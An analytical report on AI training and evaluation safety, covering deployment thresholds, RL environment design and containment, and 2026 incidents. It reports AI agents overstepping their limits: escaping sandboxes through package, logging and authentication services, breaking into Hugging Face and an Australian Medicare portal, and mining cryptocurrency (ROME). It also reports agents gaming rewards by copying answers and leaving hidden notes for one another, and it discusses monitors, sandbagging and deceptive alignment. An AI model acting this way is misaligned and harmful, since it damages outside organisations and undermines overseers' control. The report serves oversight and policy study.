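An obvious objection is that regulators cannot act on a scale. An inspector has to know whether a duty applies on a given day, and a company has to know in advance. Whether a model has been "released" is fairly clear, but whether it is "somewhat deployed" is open to dispute. Words of degree already cause trouble in law. Kwon and Casper note that rules in California and New York cover internal use but do not define the key word "extensively".

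The trouble there comes from a missing number, and regulators often put exact limits on things that vary by degree. In Britain's nuclear industry, as Ziosi and colleagues report, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is "unacceptable" and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". A rule for AI could set a threshold on each dimension. As an invented example, a developer might have to complete a safety review before any of the following:

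- a person outside the company uses the model;
- the model receives a password that can change a system the company doesn't own;
- a run continues for more than 24 hours without a person checking it;
- more than 100,000 rollouts take place with live access.

Companies could measure most of this. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose roughly how many employees can use an internal model, how long it typically works without steering (seconds, minutes, hours or days), what share of internal computing goes to such models, and which uses are forbidden. Because they expect concerns about trade secrets, they suggest publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted third parties.

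With separate thresholds, an activity could stay just under all four and still be riskier than one that far exceeds a single limit, so the limit on scale should probably be lower when affordances are high. Companies may also arrange their work to stay under the limits, a problem that Ziosi and colleagues raise about classification schemes in general. For example, a company could split a 30-hour run into two 15-hour runs and pass the notes from the first to the second, so the rule would have to count them as a single run.

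The harder problem is that outsiders can see a release, but run lengths, passwords and rollout counts appear only in the company's own logs. Release can remain the threshold on access because it is the easiest to enforce. Thresholds based on the other three would work only if developers had to keep those logs and let someone outside the company inspect them.

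## How reinforcement learning connects a model to real systems

Lathe first acts during reinforcement learning (RL), long before any customer sees it. The environment that engineers build around each attempt determines what Lathe's actions can affect.

### One step of training

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, published a detailed account of its own training in March 2026. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) covers Composer 2, a coding model that the company trained for that editor. One step of the RL stage goes like this:

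1. The training software draws a task, such as a short bug report with the code it concerns. Cursor uses each task only once.
2. A group of copies of the model attempt the task. Each copy works in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer with files, a command line and a browser.
3. A grader scores each attempt. Cursor rewards code that is correct, concise and in line with good engineering practice.
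4. The training software changes the weights in favour of the better attempts, and the changed model receives the next task.

Step 4 compares each attempt with the rest of its group. In simplified form:

change in θ ∝ Σⱼ (rⱼ − r̄) × ∇ log π(attempt j)

Here θ is the weights, rⱼ is the score of attempt j, and r̄ is the group's average score. The last term is the direction in which to move the weights to make the actions in attempt j more probable. Of Lathe's 64 attempts on the accounting bug, 10 passed. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the average is about 0.16, so each passing attempt gets a multiplier of +0.84 and each failing one gets −0.16. (Some methods also divide by the spread of scores in the group. Cursor's team doesn't, because when every attempt is equally correct, the division turns a trivial difference into a strong push.)

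The same multiplier applies to everything the model did in an attempt. Cursor's researchers apply the final score to all the text the model produced, including the summaries it writes for itself when an attempt runs long. Suppose one of Lathe's 10 passing attempts also posted a question on a public programming forum. Whether the forum was real or a copy, the update makes such posts more likely along with the fix, unless the grader checks for them and marks them down.

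Graders therefore need to check more than whether the code works. Cursor also scores coding style and communication, and takes points away when the model creates a to-do list and leaves items unfinished. It subtracts points for effort too. After the model has used x units of effort, the penalty per further unit is (1 + kx)^(−q), where k and q are constants that Cursor chooses. With illustrative values of k = 1 and q = 0.5, the penalty is about 1 point for the first unit and 0.1 for the hundredth, so the model learns to be quick on easy tasks and can still work for a long time on hard ones.

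The model still developed some harmless habits that nobody had planned. At times during training, it began to write long stretches of reasoning into code comments, or stopped using any tool except the command line. The team watched for such behaviour and added new rewards to correct it, but they could correct it only after it had appeared.

### Acting before safety training is finished

The model acts as an agent at every training step, and each step uses a slightly different version of it. In Cursor's setup, the version can change even within one attempt, because the software running the model can load new weights partway through. Lathe might open a file with one set of weights and edit it with the next. A run of, say, 10,000 steps produces 10,000 versions, few of which anyone has tested before they act. Developers can't freeze the model to test it without stopping the training.

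Developers also leave the choice of actions largely to the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality* includes an interview with the team behind ChatGPT agent, a 2025 product that operates a computer for its user. Casey Chu explained that they give the model its tools and "lock it in a room", and it works out when to use each one. OpenAI trained such agents across hundreds of thousands of virtual machines at once. His colleague Issa Fulford added that a model must be able to complete tasks at a basic level before RL begins. Developers therefore start RL with a model that can already complete basic tasks, without knowing in advance which of the available actions it will try.

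In *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October 2026, OpenAI warns that models in development "may not yet have completed safety and alignment training". Alignment training teaches a model to act as its developer intends.

Finishing that training may not be enough if it covered the wrong situations. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that the vast majority of Claude 4's alignment training was ordinary chat, with no tool use by agents. This had worked for models that people mostly talked to, but it did not work for a test of whether models misbehave as agents. When Anthropic repeated a reduced version of the training on a smaller model, the rate of misbehaviour fell only slightly and soon levelled off. Skill with tools and good conduct with tools can therefore develop at different speeds. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was applying its main alignment techniques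 across more stages of RL on its most capable models and expanding training on behaviour that could harm external systems.

Developers depend more on containment until that training has taken hold. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company relies more heavily on sandboxing and monitoring during training, "when alignment is less certain", than after deployment. The systems an environment connects to therefore matter most during training, which customers don't see.

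### Why developers want realistic environments

The safest sandbox would be empty, but developers add realistic tools because a model learns the habits that its training environment rewards, and those habits may fail in a different setting. Machine learning researchers call this train-test mismatch. If the editing tool in Lathe's sandbox silently corrects a misspelt file name, Lathe never learns to check the spelling, and the customer's stricter tool then rejects its work.

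Cursor's researchers made reducing this mismatch a central aim. They trained Composer 2 in the same harness the finished product uses, with equivalent tools, and ran a separate copy of the product's server software for the training machines to call. They used a fixed version of the real product to test checkpoints during the run.

Cursor's results give a hint of how much the harness matters. Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public set of software repair tasks, Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 in Cursor's harness, while Moonshot AI had reported 73.0. Composer 2 scored 73.7 in Cursor's harness, so the gap between the two Kimi K2.5 scores is about as large as the gain from Kimi K2.5 to Composer 2. Other differences in testing may explain part of the gap.

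Cursor's training environment differs from its product in some ways. Some tools are stricter in training than in use, to teach the model to make precise requests, and engineers removed others to make the model easier to steer.

Cursor closely reproduced its product's tools and interface for training, and the largest difference is in network access. Every internet request from a training machine passes through a filter, which enforces detailed rules about which requests are allowed and removes sensitive information from them. Cursor built the filter to limit effects on the outside world. Programs inside the machine need no special settings to use it, so they behave much as they would on a customer's computer. The model still had some live access, so Composer 2 was not trained offline.

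### Simulated, stored and live environments

A developer can train Lathe to use the web by building an imitation of it, saving a copy or connecting to the real web.

| Environment | What the model can learn | What it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated sites and services | Actions with consequences, such as placing and cancelling an order, within what the builders programmed | Only the simulation, if the sandbox holds |
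| Stored copy of the web | Searching, reading and comparing real pages as they stood when someone saved them | Only the copy, if the sandbox holds |
| Live access | Whatever real sites do, including sign-in, changing layouts and failures | Any outside system that accepts its requests |

Simulations suit tasks in which the model has to change something. Lathe can send refunds through a simulated payment service, and the grader can then check the simulated accounts. Simulations are also useful for teaching caution. RL can penalise only what the model has done, so Lathe has to make a mistake to learn from it, and in a simulation it can wipe a customer database a hundred times without harming any customer. But a simulated shop has only the faults and surprises that somebody thought to include.

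A stored copy of web pages is as untidy as the real ones, and its answers don't change. If the task is to find which version of a library fixed a certain bug, the grader can use the same correct answer for the whole run. But the copy goes out of date. It also handles interactive pages poorly, because the response to a form depends on what the visitor types, and nobody can save every possible response.

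Live access removes these limits but creates other problems, some of which affect training. The comparison within a group assumes that all 64 attempts faced the same task. If a website goes down halfway through, some attempts fail for reasons unrelated to the model's choices, and the update moves the weights in a partly random direction.

Live access also affects other people, even if the model behaves perfectly. All 64 copies may request the same page of a small volunteer-run site at the same moment, and this can happen all day in a run with thousands of tasks. Tasks that involve writing leave posts, accounts or orders on other people's systems. With live access, contact with the world therefore begins during training, by the developer's choice rather than through an escape or accident.

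Developers can combine these approaches. OpenAI uses simulated internet environments alongside its stored pages, according to The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access*. Cursor's filter allows limited live access.

### Connections that are not part of the task

A sandbox without a browser can still be connected to other systems. It belongs to a larger computing cluster, which needs services that are not part of the task. Before Lathe can run the accounting program, its sandbox may need a software library, which a shared package service fetches from a public collection. Logging services record what each attempt did so that engineers can find faults, and sign-in services check which machines and people may use which resources. A sandbox that can send requests to any of these services is connected to it, and if that service can reach the internet, the sandbox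 may have an indirect route there too.

OpenAI found these links hard to secure. Business Standard reported in October 2026 that the company had reduced the connections through which models could reach the internet, but had kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. OpenAI then had teams of its own AI agents look for vulnerabilities, and they found some in almost all of these services that allowed limited forms of internet access. The company says it has since patched the software, tightened its network limits and told the suppliers. Hardware can also be a link. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the agents found a way to pass signals between tasks through the processor.

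Cutting every link would stop the work, because tests still need some outside connections to run and to let staff watch them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*). In Cursor's training, such connections extend across companies and continents. After each step, Cursor's software uploads the change in the weights to cloud storage, and an outside company, Fireworks AI, downloads it to run the model on clusters in the United States and Europe. The environments run in four regions. This arrangement is efficient, but no one could shut it down by disconnecting a single building.

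A developer can still arrange a model's connections to real systems so that a single failure does not expose them. In August OpenAI described controls designed so that breaking one task or supporting service would not open a path to the internet. If two independent barriers each fail once in a thousand attempts, both fail together once in a million. But the barriers are not independent if they rely on the same network settings, because one wrong entry can defeat both.

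### What changed in 2026

In the summer of 2026, some frontier training runs still had tools with internet access. After OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused its frontier models on research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It reviewed each type of work separately before letting it resume. It also stopped RL for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. OpenAI classed frontier RL runs among its highest-risk activities because they can combine advanced abilities with tools, sensitive systems and network connections.

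Anthropic made a narrower change. It paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks after Claude models acted without authorisation on real systems during tests, according to its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* (2026) that most RL had resumed by then, but some high-risk environments stayed closed until staff had reviewed them by hand or updated an automatic detector. If a model tries to probe the environment aggressively or reach the internet without permission, the detector is meant to block the action, end the task and alert a person. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, point out that Anthropic had previously said it would not need to pause if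 it followed its own safeguards.

Anthropic is concerned about what environments reward as well as what they connect to. In its later assessment of the incidents, it says it has renewed its efforts to repair or remove environments that encourage misaligned behaviour. It also says that reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task properly, becomes harder to reduce as models advance. Cutting an environment's internet connection doesn't solve these problems, because a model can learn misaligned behaviour in a sealed sandbox and carry it into deployment.

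OpenAI went further, announcing on 23 October that all its frontier models now train without live internet access. They use an "offline world", a stored version of the web in which they "can still learn to browse, search, and use applications" (OpenAI, quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents*, 2026). The same statement suggests that this offline world already existed on 20 September, when a model in training got outside it and OpenAI paused frontier training until 1 October. The October announcement therefore described a practice that had already failed once, now with stronger containment. The policy still applied on 18 November, when OpenAI listed three layers of containment: sandboxes that limit what the model may do, virtual machines that separate it from the underlying computer, and network barriers that cut the whole cluster off from the internet.

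Constantin reports that Anthropic cut live access for its internal evaluations on 9 October. The rule applies to tests, and its effect on RL depends on how Anthropic runs its training environments.

### Does training need the live internet?

Engadget reports that OpenAI says the live internet isn't necessary for training or for "most evaluation". There are good reasons to take this seriously. OpenAI sells agents that browse websites and operate apps, so it would be hurt if offline training made them worse. Its models also keep their browsers, computer-use tools and coding environments in offline training, so they still practise the actions customers will ask for. RL also requires grading the model's attempts, which is often easier with stored pages that have fixed answers than with live ones.

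Composer 2 partly supports this. It was trained with all internet traffic passing through a filter, and it scored 61.3 on a benchmark drawn from real coding sessions by Cursor's engineers, against 36.0 for Kimi K2.5. But the gain also reflects additional pretraining on code, and Cursor wrote the benchmark. Coding is also a favourable case because a codebase and its tests fit inside one virtual machine, unlike a travel site with changing prices, a sign-in page and other customers buying the last seats.

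IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) reports that OpenAI considers internet access useful for teaching models to browse, but sees a danger in what a capable, misaligned agent could do with it. OpenAI plans to restrict access only until better safeguards justify widening it, which suggests that it sees some benefit in live access. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has also used live access for realism. According to OpenAI, the institute turned on live internet for one cyber test to bring conditions closer to a human attacker's.

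A company can probably train a very capable agent without access to live websites, and this is the part of the claim that matters most for safety. The claim is less convincing if it means the agent will be just as good at everything. It is likely to do worse on tasks where sites change, respond to the visitor or involve other people. Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of one model on the same tasks, one with stored and simulated sites and the other with live ones, and comparing them on unfamiliar websites.

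A separate objection is the burden of cutting off internet access, though some estimates of it concern a more drastic step than OpenAI's. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that disconnecting whole data centres from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that he also doubted whether the safety benefit would justify the burden for a company that acted alone. OpenAI's rule cuts off only the models and the clusters they run on. Even this takes constant work, because thousands of researchers build and alter the environments, and any change can accidentally open a connection to the internet. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer, quoted in Lowyat.NET's *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, considers the problem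 harder than the public assumes but solvable.

Adler's point about acting alone also applies to the rule that OpenAI did adopt, because it binds no other developer. For example, Cursor put Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 through another long round of RL. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* documents what Cursor did with the model, but not what connections Moonshot allowed when it first trained it. Other companies can do the same as Cursor because Moonshot published the weights. The company that runs the second round sets its own limits on live access, whatever limits the original developer observed.

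## Harm during a training run, before any test

The company that runs RL sets the limits on what its model can reach, but it has to set them before it knows what the model will be able to do by the end of the run. Some people therefore argue that serious harm could come before any safety test. Their argument has four steps:

1. A model's abilities grow during the run.
2. The model acts during the run.
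3. Its developer tests for dangerous abilities only at intervals.
4. The model can therefore use a dangerous ability before anyone has measured it.

We can conclude only that a model can cause harm during a training run, before any test. How much this matters depends on how much the model changes between tests and what it can affect in the meantime.

### What changes during a run

Steady improvement during training can produce a sudden new ability. Suppose that breaking into a certain kind of system takes ten steps and Lathe must get every one right. If it gets each step right 80 per cent of the time, it succeeds in about 11 per cent of attempts (0.8¹⁰). Once it gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, it succeeds in about 60 per cent. Testers who looked only at the earlier point would have seen Lathe usually fail.

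A model's conduct can change during training, as well as its skill. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an OpenAI training run in which agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their environment when the tools they were meant to use were missing or broken. Some of them earned rewards this way. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program exploited a weakness to access the original, copied the answer and received the reward for success. OpenAI acknowledges that such rewards can reinforce the behaviour, so a test at the start of a run could underestimate how often the model takes unauthorised actions later in it.

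A model acts during a training run only in reinforcement learning, and even then its actions affect outsiders only if the developer allows live access or containment fails.

### How much training happens between tests

Early safety policies often spaced tests by compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which also counts improvements in algorithms. It also called for tests at least every three months. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, set the interval at a twofold increase. In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase.

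Suppose a developer tests whenever cumulative compute has grown by a factor of k. When the next test arrives, the share of all compute so far that the developer has spent since the last one is:

1 − 1/k

If a developer tests at every fourfold increase in compute, 75 per cent of the compute used by the time of each test has been used since the previous one. The share is 50 per cent for twofold intervals and about 83 per cent for sixfold. If Lathe's run uses one unit of compute a day for 64 days, fourfold tests fall on days 1, 4, 16 and 64, so 48 days pass between the last two. Twofold tests would leave a gap of 32 days. To keep the gap to 10 per cent of the compute, the developer would need a test at every 1.11-fold increase, or about 40 tests after day 1 instead of the 3 at fourfold intervals.

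Spacing tests this way is sensible because general ability tends to grow roughly with the logarithm of compute, so each fourfold increase in compute adds about the same amount. The step from 16 to 64 units then brings a third of Lathe's improvement since day 1, even though it uses three quarters of the compute. A developer can also set its alarm well below the level of ability that worries it, so that the model will probably not pass both between one test and the next.

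However, the number of rollouts grows in proportion to the compute spent on RL, and something could go wrong in each one. If a developer tested at fourfold intervals during an RL run of 2 million evenly spaced rollouts, 1.5 million of them would take place between the last two tests, even though the model would have improved by only one step.

A rule based on total compute can also miss the RL phase entirely. Suppose Lathe's pretraining takes 100 units of compute and RL takes 50. Total compute grows by a factor of only 1.5, so neither a twofold nor a fourfold rule would trigger a test during RL, the only phase in which Lathe acts. A calendar rule like Anthropic's three-month limit helps, although an RL run can be shorter than three months.

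The Frontier Model Forum also estimated that thorough assessments take up to a couple of weeks. If training continues meanwhile, the results describe an earlier version of the model. In a 60-day RL run, the model would get almost another quarter of its training during a two-week assessment. In a quicker method, which the Forum calls a relative capability assessment, developers check whether the new model scores lower than one they already consider safe. This works only until the new model overtakes the old one, which is when its abilities become unfamiliar.

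By December 2025, nine of the twelve company policies that METR compared covered the timing or frequency of tests. By then OpenAI had revised its framework to emphasise automated tests that can keep up with frequent model updates, backed by more thorough reviews, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, refers to evaluating systemic risks "before deployment". Three months later, the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework again and moving safeguards earlier in development, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework* reported. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026 with one built around periodic risk reports.

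OpenAI now also monitors every frontier RL run continuously and in layers, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Probes look for patterns in the model's internal activity, other models review its reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents can read a whole transcript before they alert a person. This shortens the wait for information from weeks to minutes, but a monitor can raise an alarm only once the model has started to do something, whereas a test can show what the model is able to do before it does it for real.

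### Three cases

Three incidents have public accounts detailed enough to compare.

| | ROME (paper of December 2025) | Medicare portal, 18 June 2026 | OpenAI training run, 20 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Phase** | RL | Training or evaluation: OpenAI does not separate them | RL |
| **Outside contact** | Unauthorised connection to an outside machine | Non-public files on an Australian government portal | Questions to a public chatbot |
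| **Time to discovery** | Firewall alerts over several runs before the team found the cause | About eight weeks | Up to 15 minutes |
| **Known harm** | Computing power diverted from training | Internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics exposed | None reported outside OpenAI |

### The run of 20 September

In September, the agent had to identify the person behind a blog post from a set of clues, using a stored copy of the web. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the search tool returned unrelated results, so the agent guessed which public benchmark the question came from and looked through that benchmark's files for the answer. When that failed, it found a gap in the network controls and got a reply from a public chatbot outside. It then sent the chatbot 18 more questions, most containing clues from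 the task.

OpenAI considered this "a lot less severe" than some earlier incidents, which is fair, since an outside company received some odd questions and nobody reported damage. The incident still revealed problems with several safeguards. OpenAI says the reward signal already penalised this behaviour correctly, but the agent did it anyway. A penalty makes an action less likely in later rollouts but cannot stop it in the current one, and one update may not be enough to remove the behaviour.

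Detection worked better than shutdown. The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff were confused about whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. A hypothetical run that starts 1,000 rollouts a minute would start about 150,000 more during that delay.

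OpenAI has since built a system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, as the Chinese technology site ITHome reported in November. At the same hypothetical pace, fewer than 600 rollouts would start in that time. But the 35 seconds start when the order is given, and most of the delay in September came before that.

OpenAI ended the affected run, decided never to resume training that model, and then halted other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The company's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. RL and internal use resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, though some copies of Singh's October report for Reuters date the incident to 2 September, which would make the gap 29 days. This halt was separate from the two-week pause in August. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued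 during that earlier pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

The September case fits the four-step argument only in part. OpenAI had known since the Hugging Face breach two months earlier that its strongest models could get out of a sandbox, so it would have learned little from a capability test the day before. OpenAI had overestimated its network controls, and having its own staff attack those controls more often would have helped more than testing the model more often. It responded by adding blocking at two independent layers and speeding up its security testing.

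### The Medicare portal

An experimental OpenAI model had to find out how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The obvious source was a portal that researchers use for aggregate statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The portal blocked some of the agent's requests. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "found a way around those blocks", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

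The agent reached internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records, which are held in systems separate from the portal. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models also accessed the systems of three other public bodies, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the Victorian Department of Health and the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had earlier described the contact with those three as normal use of public information. He called the impact of the Medicare incident "relatively minor", which seems right for the data involved.

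This incident took far longer to discover than the September one. OpenAI identified the activity in mid-August, while reviewing old logs because of the Hugging Face breach. It notified the government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the access, and Albanese made the case public on 24 September. Australian government systems also failed to detect the breach, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the investigation will examine why. If the agent had taken something sensitive, the theft would have gone unnoticed for just as long.

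Press accounts differ on whether the agent was in training or evaluation. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* places the access in a "training exercise" but later refers to an evaluation. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) places it "during internal training and evaluation". OpenAI had begun RL runs for several research models in May and June, so the date is consistent with training, but OpenAI could equally have been testing a checkpoint. The public evidence establishes that the model was internal and experimental, and that the access happened before any release.

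The phase matters because training changes the model's weights, while evaluation does not. If this was a training rollout and the agent found the right figure, the update may have made it slightly more likely to go around a refusal next time, unless the grader penalised the method.

More frequent capability tests might also have missed this case, because they measure whether a model can break into a system when a tester asks it to. The Medicare agent was asked only to answer a question about medicine spending. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) already tracked cybersecurity. It listed "Undermining Safeguards" only as a research category, meaning an area that could pose severe risks but did not yet meet the company's criteria for full tracking. A developer could therefore have measured a model's hacking skill quite accurately without learning how readily the model would use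 it on an ordinary research question.

### More than 100 organisations

The Medicare notice was one of many. Singh reported that by 23 October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents. This count is the best public indication of how widespread such contact was, but it is rough.

The figure counts organisations, so one with ten incidents appears once. It also does not separate training from evaluation or show how serious each case was. A notice might concern a break-in or a few requests that a website did not permit. The total may still grow, because OpenAI's review covers petabytes of agent logs. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said in September that staff were prioritising cases by severity, so later notices are more likely to concern milder ones. He also let other companies decide whether to disclose vulnerabilities that OpenAI's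 agents had found in their systems, so outsiders may never learn the details of some cases.

Still, a single accident is unlikely to account for 100 organisations. Contact with outside systems before release had become a recurring event at OpenAI, even if most of it did little damage.

### ROME

This kind of incident does not require a model with frontier ability. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report from a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, describes ROME, an open-source coding agent trained on more than a million recorded attempts at tasks. ROME solved 57.4 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, and under 25 per cent of a harder set of command-line tasks. The team reported that ROME outperformed models of similar size and rivalled some much larger ones.

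During reinforcement learning, the agent ROME tried to reach internal systems, opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine and used some of the training chips to mine cryptocurrency. Its tasks required none of this. The first sign was firewall alerts, which the team initially took for an ordinary security problem. The alerts recurred over several runs before the researchers matched their timing to the agent's actions.

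The team had built its sandbox system partly to prevent such problems, with separate network rules for each sandbox and safeguards meant to confine any failure to the task where it began. The harm was mostly to the developer, in wasted computing power and possible legal trouble. A test for the abilities that safety policies usually track, such as helping to make a biological weapon, would not have identified ROME as dangerous. The incident depended on what the agent could access and what RL had led it to try, and even a model with modest abilities can do harm if its access or learned behavior is unsafe.

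### Theft of an unreleased checkpoint

Unlike these cases, checkpoint theft requires no action by the model, so a better-behaved model or a closely monitored rollout would not prevent it. Theft can also happen during pretraining, when the model can't act.

A stolen checkpoint could be more dangerous than the released model because it lacks the filters that surround that model and may also lack later safety training. Even an unfinished model could be useful to a thief with enough chips and skill to continue training it, just as Cursor did further training on Kimi K2.5.

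Long gaps between tests can leave a model's weights underprotected against theft. According to METR, companies that set capability thresholds also promise to protect the weights against more sophisticated thieves as a model approaches those thresholds. If three quarters of the compute used so far came after the last test, the company may be guarding the current checkpoint as if it were the weaker model that it tested. The company could instead protect every checkpoint from the first day at the level it expects the finished model to need. That takes up researchers' time throughout the run, and the protection will still be too weak if the forecast is too low.

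Offline training makes it harder for a model or a remote intruder to copy weights out over the internet. It does less to stop employees who have legitimate access. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes AI companies' security as lacking and raises the possibility that an insider could pass weights to a foreign government, though it reports no such theft.

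The lack of a known case is weak evidence that the risk is small. If 50 frontier runs had ended without a theft, the rule of thumb from the section on deployment would give an upper limit of 6 per cent per run, which is still high for an event that nobody could undo. Copying a file also leaves the original in place, so a company might not know about a theft.

### A model that hides its aims

A model might also learn during training to conceal its goals. In METR's summary of company policies, deceptive alignment means that a model appears to share its developer's goals when monitored while secretly pursuing its own. This would also undermine the interval argument's remedy of more frequent testing, because a model that deliberately performs badly on a test for dangerous capabilities would pass however often it was tested.

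RL alone might not remove such a model's hidden aims. Suppose two versions of Lathe fix the accounting bug in exactly the same way, one because it is trying to help and the other because it has worked out that good behaviour will get it released. Both attempts receive the same score, because the difference in motive affects the score only if it shows up in an action or in reasoning that the grader also checks.

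None of the three incidents is evidence of this. The September agent was trying to get the answer to its question, and the monitoring system detected it. The Medicare agent was also trying to get an answer, and two months later OpenAI could reconstruct much of what it had done from the logs. ROME is harder to interpret because mining cryptocurrency had nothing to do with its tasks, but unplanned behaviour during RL does not imply a concealed plan. Agents that take shortcuts and leave records are a more ordinary problem, though they can still do damage.

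Researchers have begun to look for hidden harm during training. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research, who will have access to internal material such as checkpoints and training data. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Altman had pledged. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine, among other claims, whether training encouraged models to subvert their developer's intentions and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. Checkpoints from different points in a run could show when a tendency first appeared, if OpenAI makes the right ones available.

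## Tests that reach real systems, and tests that models recognise

The outside assessors at OpenAI will study checkpoints and training data, but most evidence about a model's safety still comes from evaluations. An evaluation leaves the weights unchanged but can otherwise look much like a training run, since both put an agent in a sandbox with tools and score its attempts. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into other organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking skill.

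A test of a dangerous ability can be riskier than ordinary use. Testers want to know the most a model could do for a determined attacker, so they switch off the filters that would block a customer's harmful request. They also give the model far more time and computing power than customers get, so that it doesn't fail for lack of effort. The tasks are also designed to be hostile, so a model that gets out of the sandbox already has instructions to attack something.

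OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) measures how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure outside its assigned task on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking problems. The rate could be more than 100 times lower with the system prompt and harness that customers get than in the test setup. At a 100-fold difference, 10,000 test runs would produce about as many such attempts as a million runs of the same problems in the product. The experiments are preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its tests.

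### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI's technical report confirms that the July break-in at Hugging Face happened during internal cybersecurity evaluations, not during training as some news reports said. Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model of similar size that did most of the damage. OpenAI never intended to release the research model, so a check made only at release would not have covered it.

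Training did contribute to the break-in, which happened during testing. In May, agents in training runs got stuck on tasks that needed files they couldn't reach, and some began leaving notes for one another in a shared service that supplies software packages. The research model also came partly from the training run, described in the previous section, in which agents increasingly learned to probe their environment.

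ExploitGym made the habit more likely to appear. In OpenAI's tests, no model had solved 198 of its 898 problems, and some of those may be impossible. These unsolved problems were 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the problems that agents discussed on their improvised message board. An unsolved problem was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents also became more likely to join the board the longer they worked.

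On 8 July agents reached the public internet through the package service. Over the next few days they collected login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed, and used these along with flaws in the company's systems. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one machine to administrator-level access on several clusters in less than 13 hours.

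METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports about 1,200 agents on the board, of which about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI describes the agents as cheating by looking for solutions online, while METR's investigators thought the agents mainly wanted to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. On either reading, the agents were pursuing a good score and were not hostile to Hugging Face. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the investigators could examine only 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had asked them to cover, so their work does not independently check what OpenAI missed before then.

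It missed a lot. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Staff traced this to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after agents overloaded the package service, staff found that agents had taken control of it. They closed that route and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, and the next day agents found another way out.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July, 12 days after they had first reached the internet.

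Test runs affected one another even though the weights were frozen. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to regain administrator access. In the notation of the first section, θ stayed fixed while the stored state *s* carried information between runs and between models.

### Connections left open by mistake

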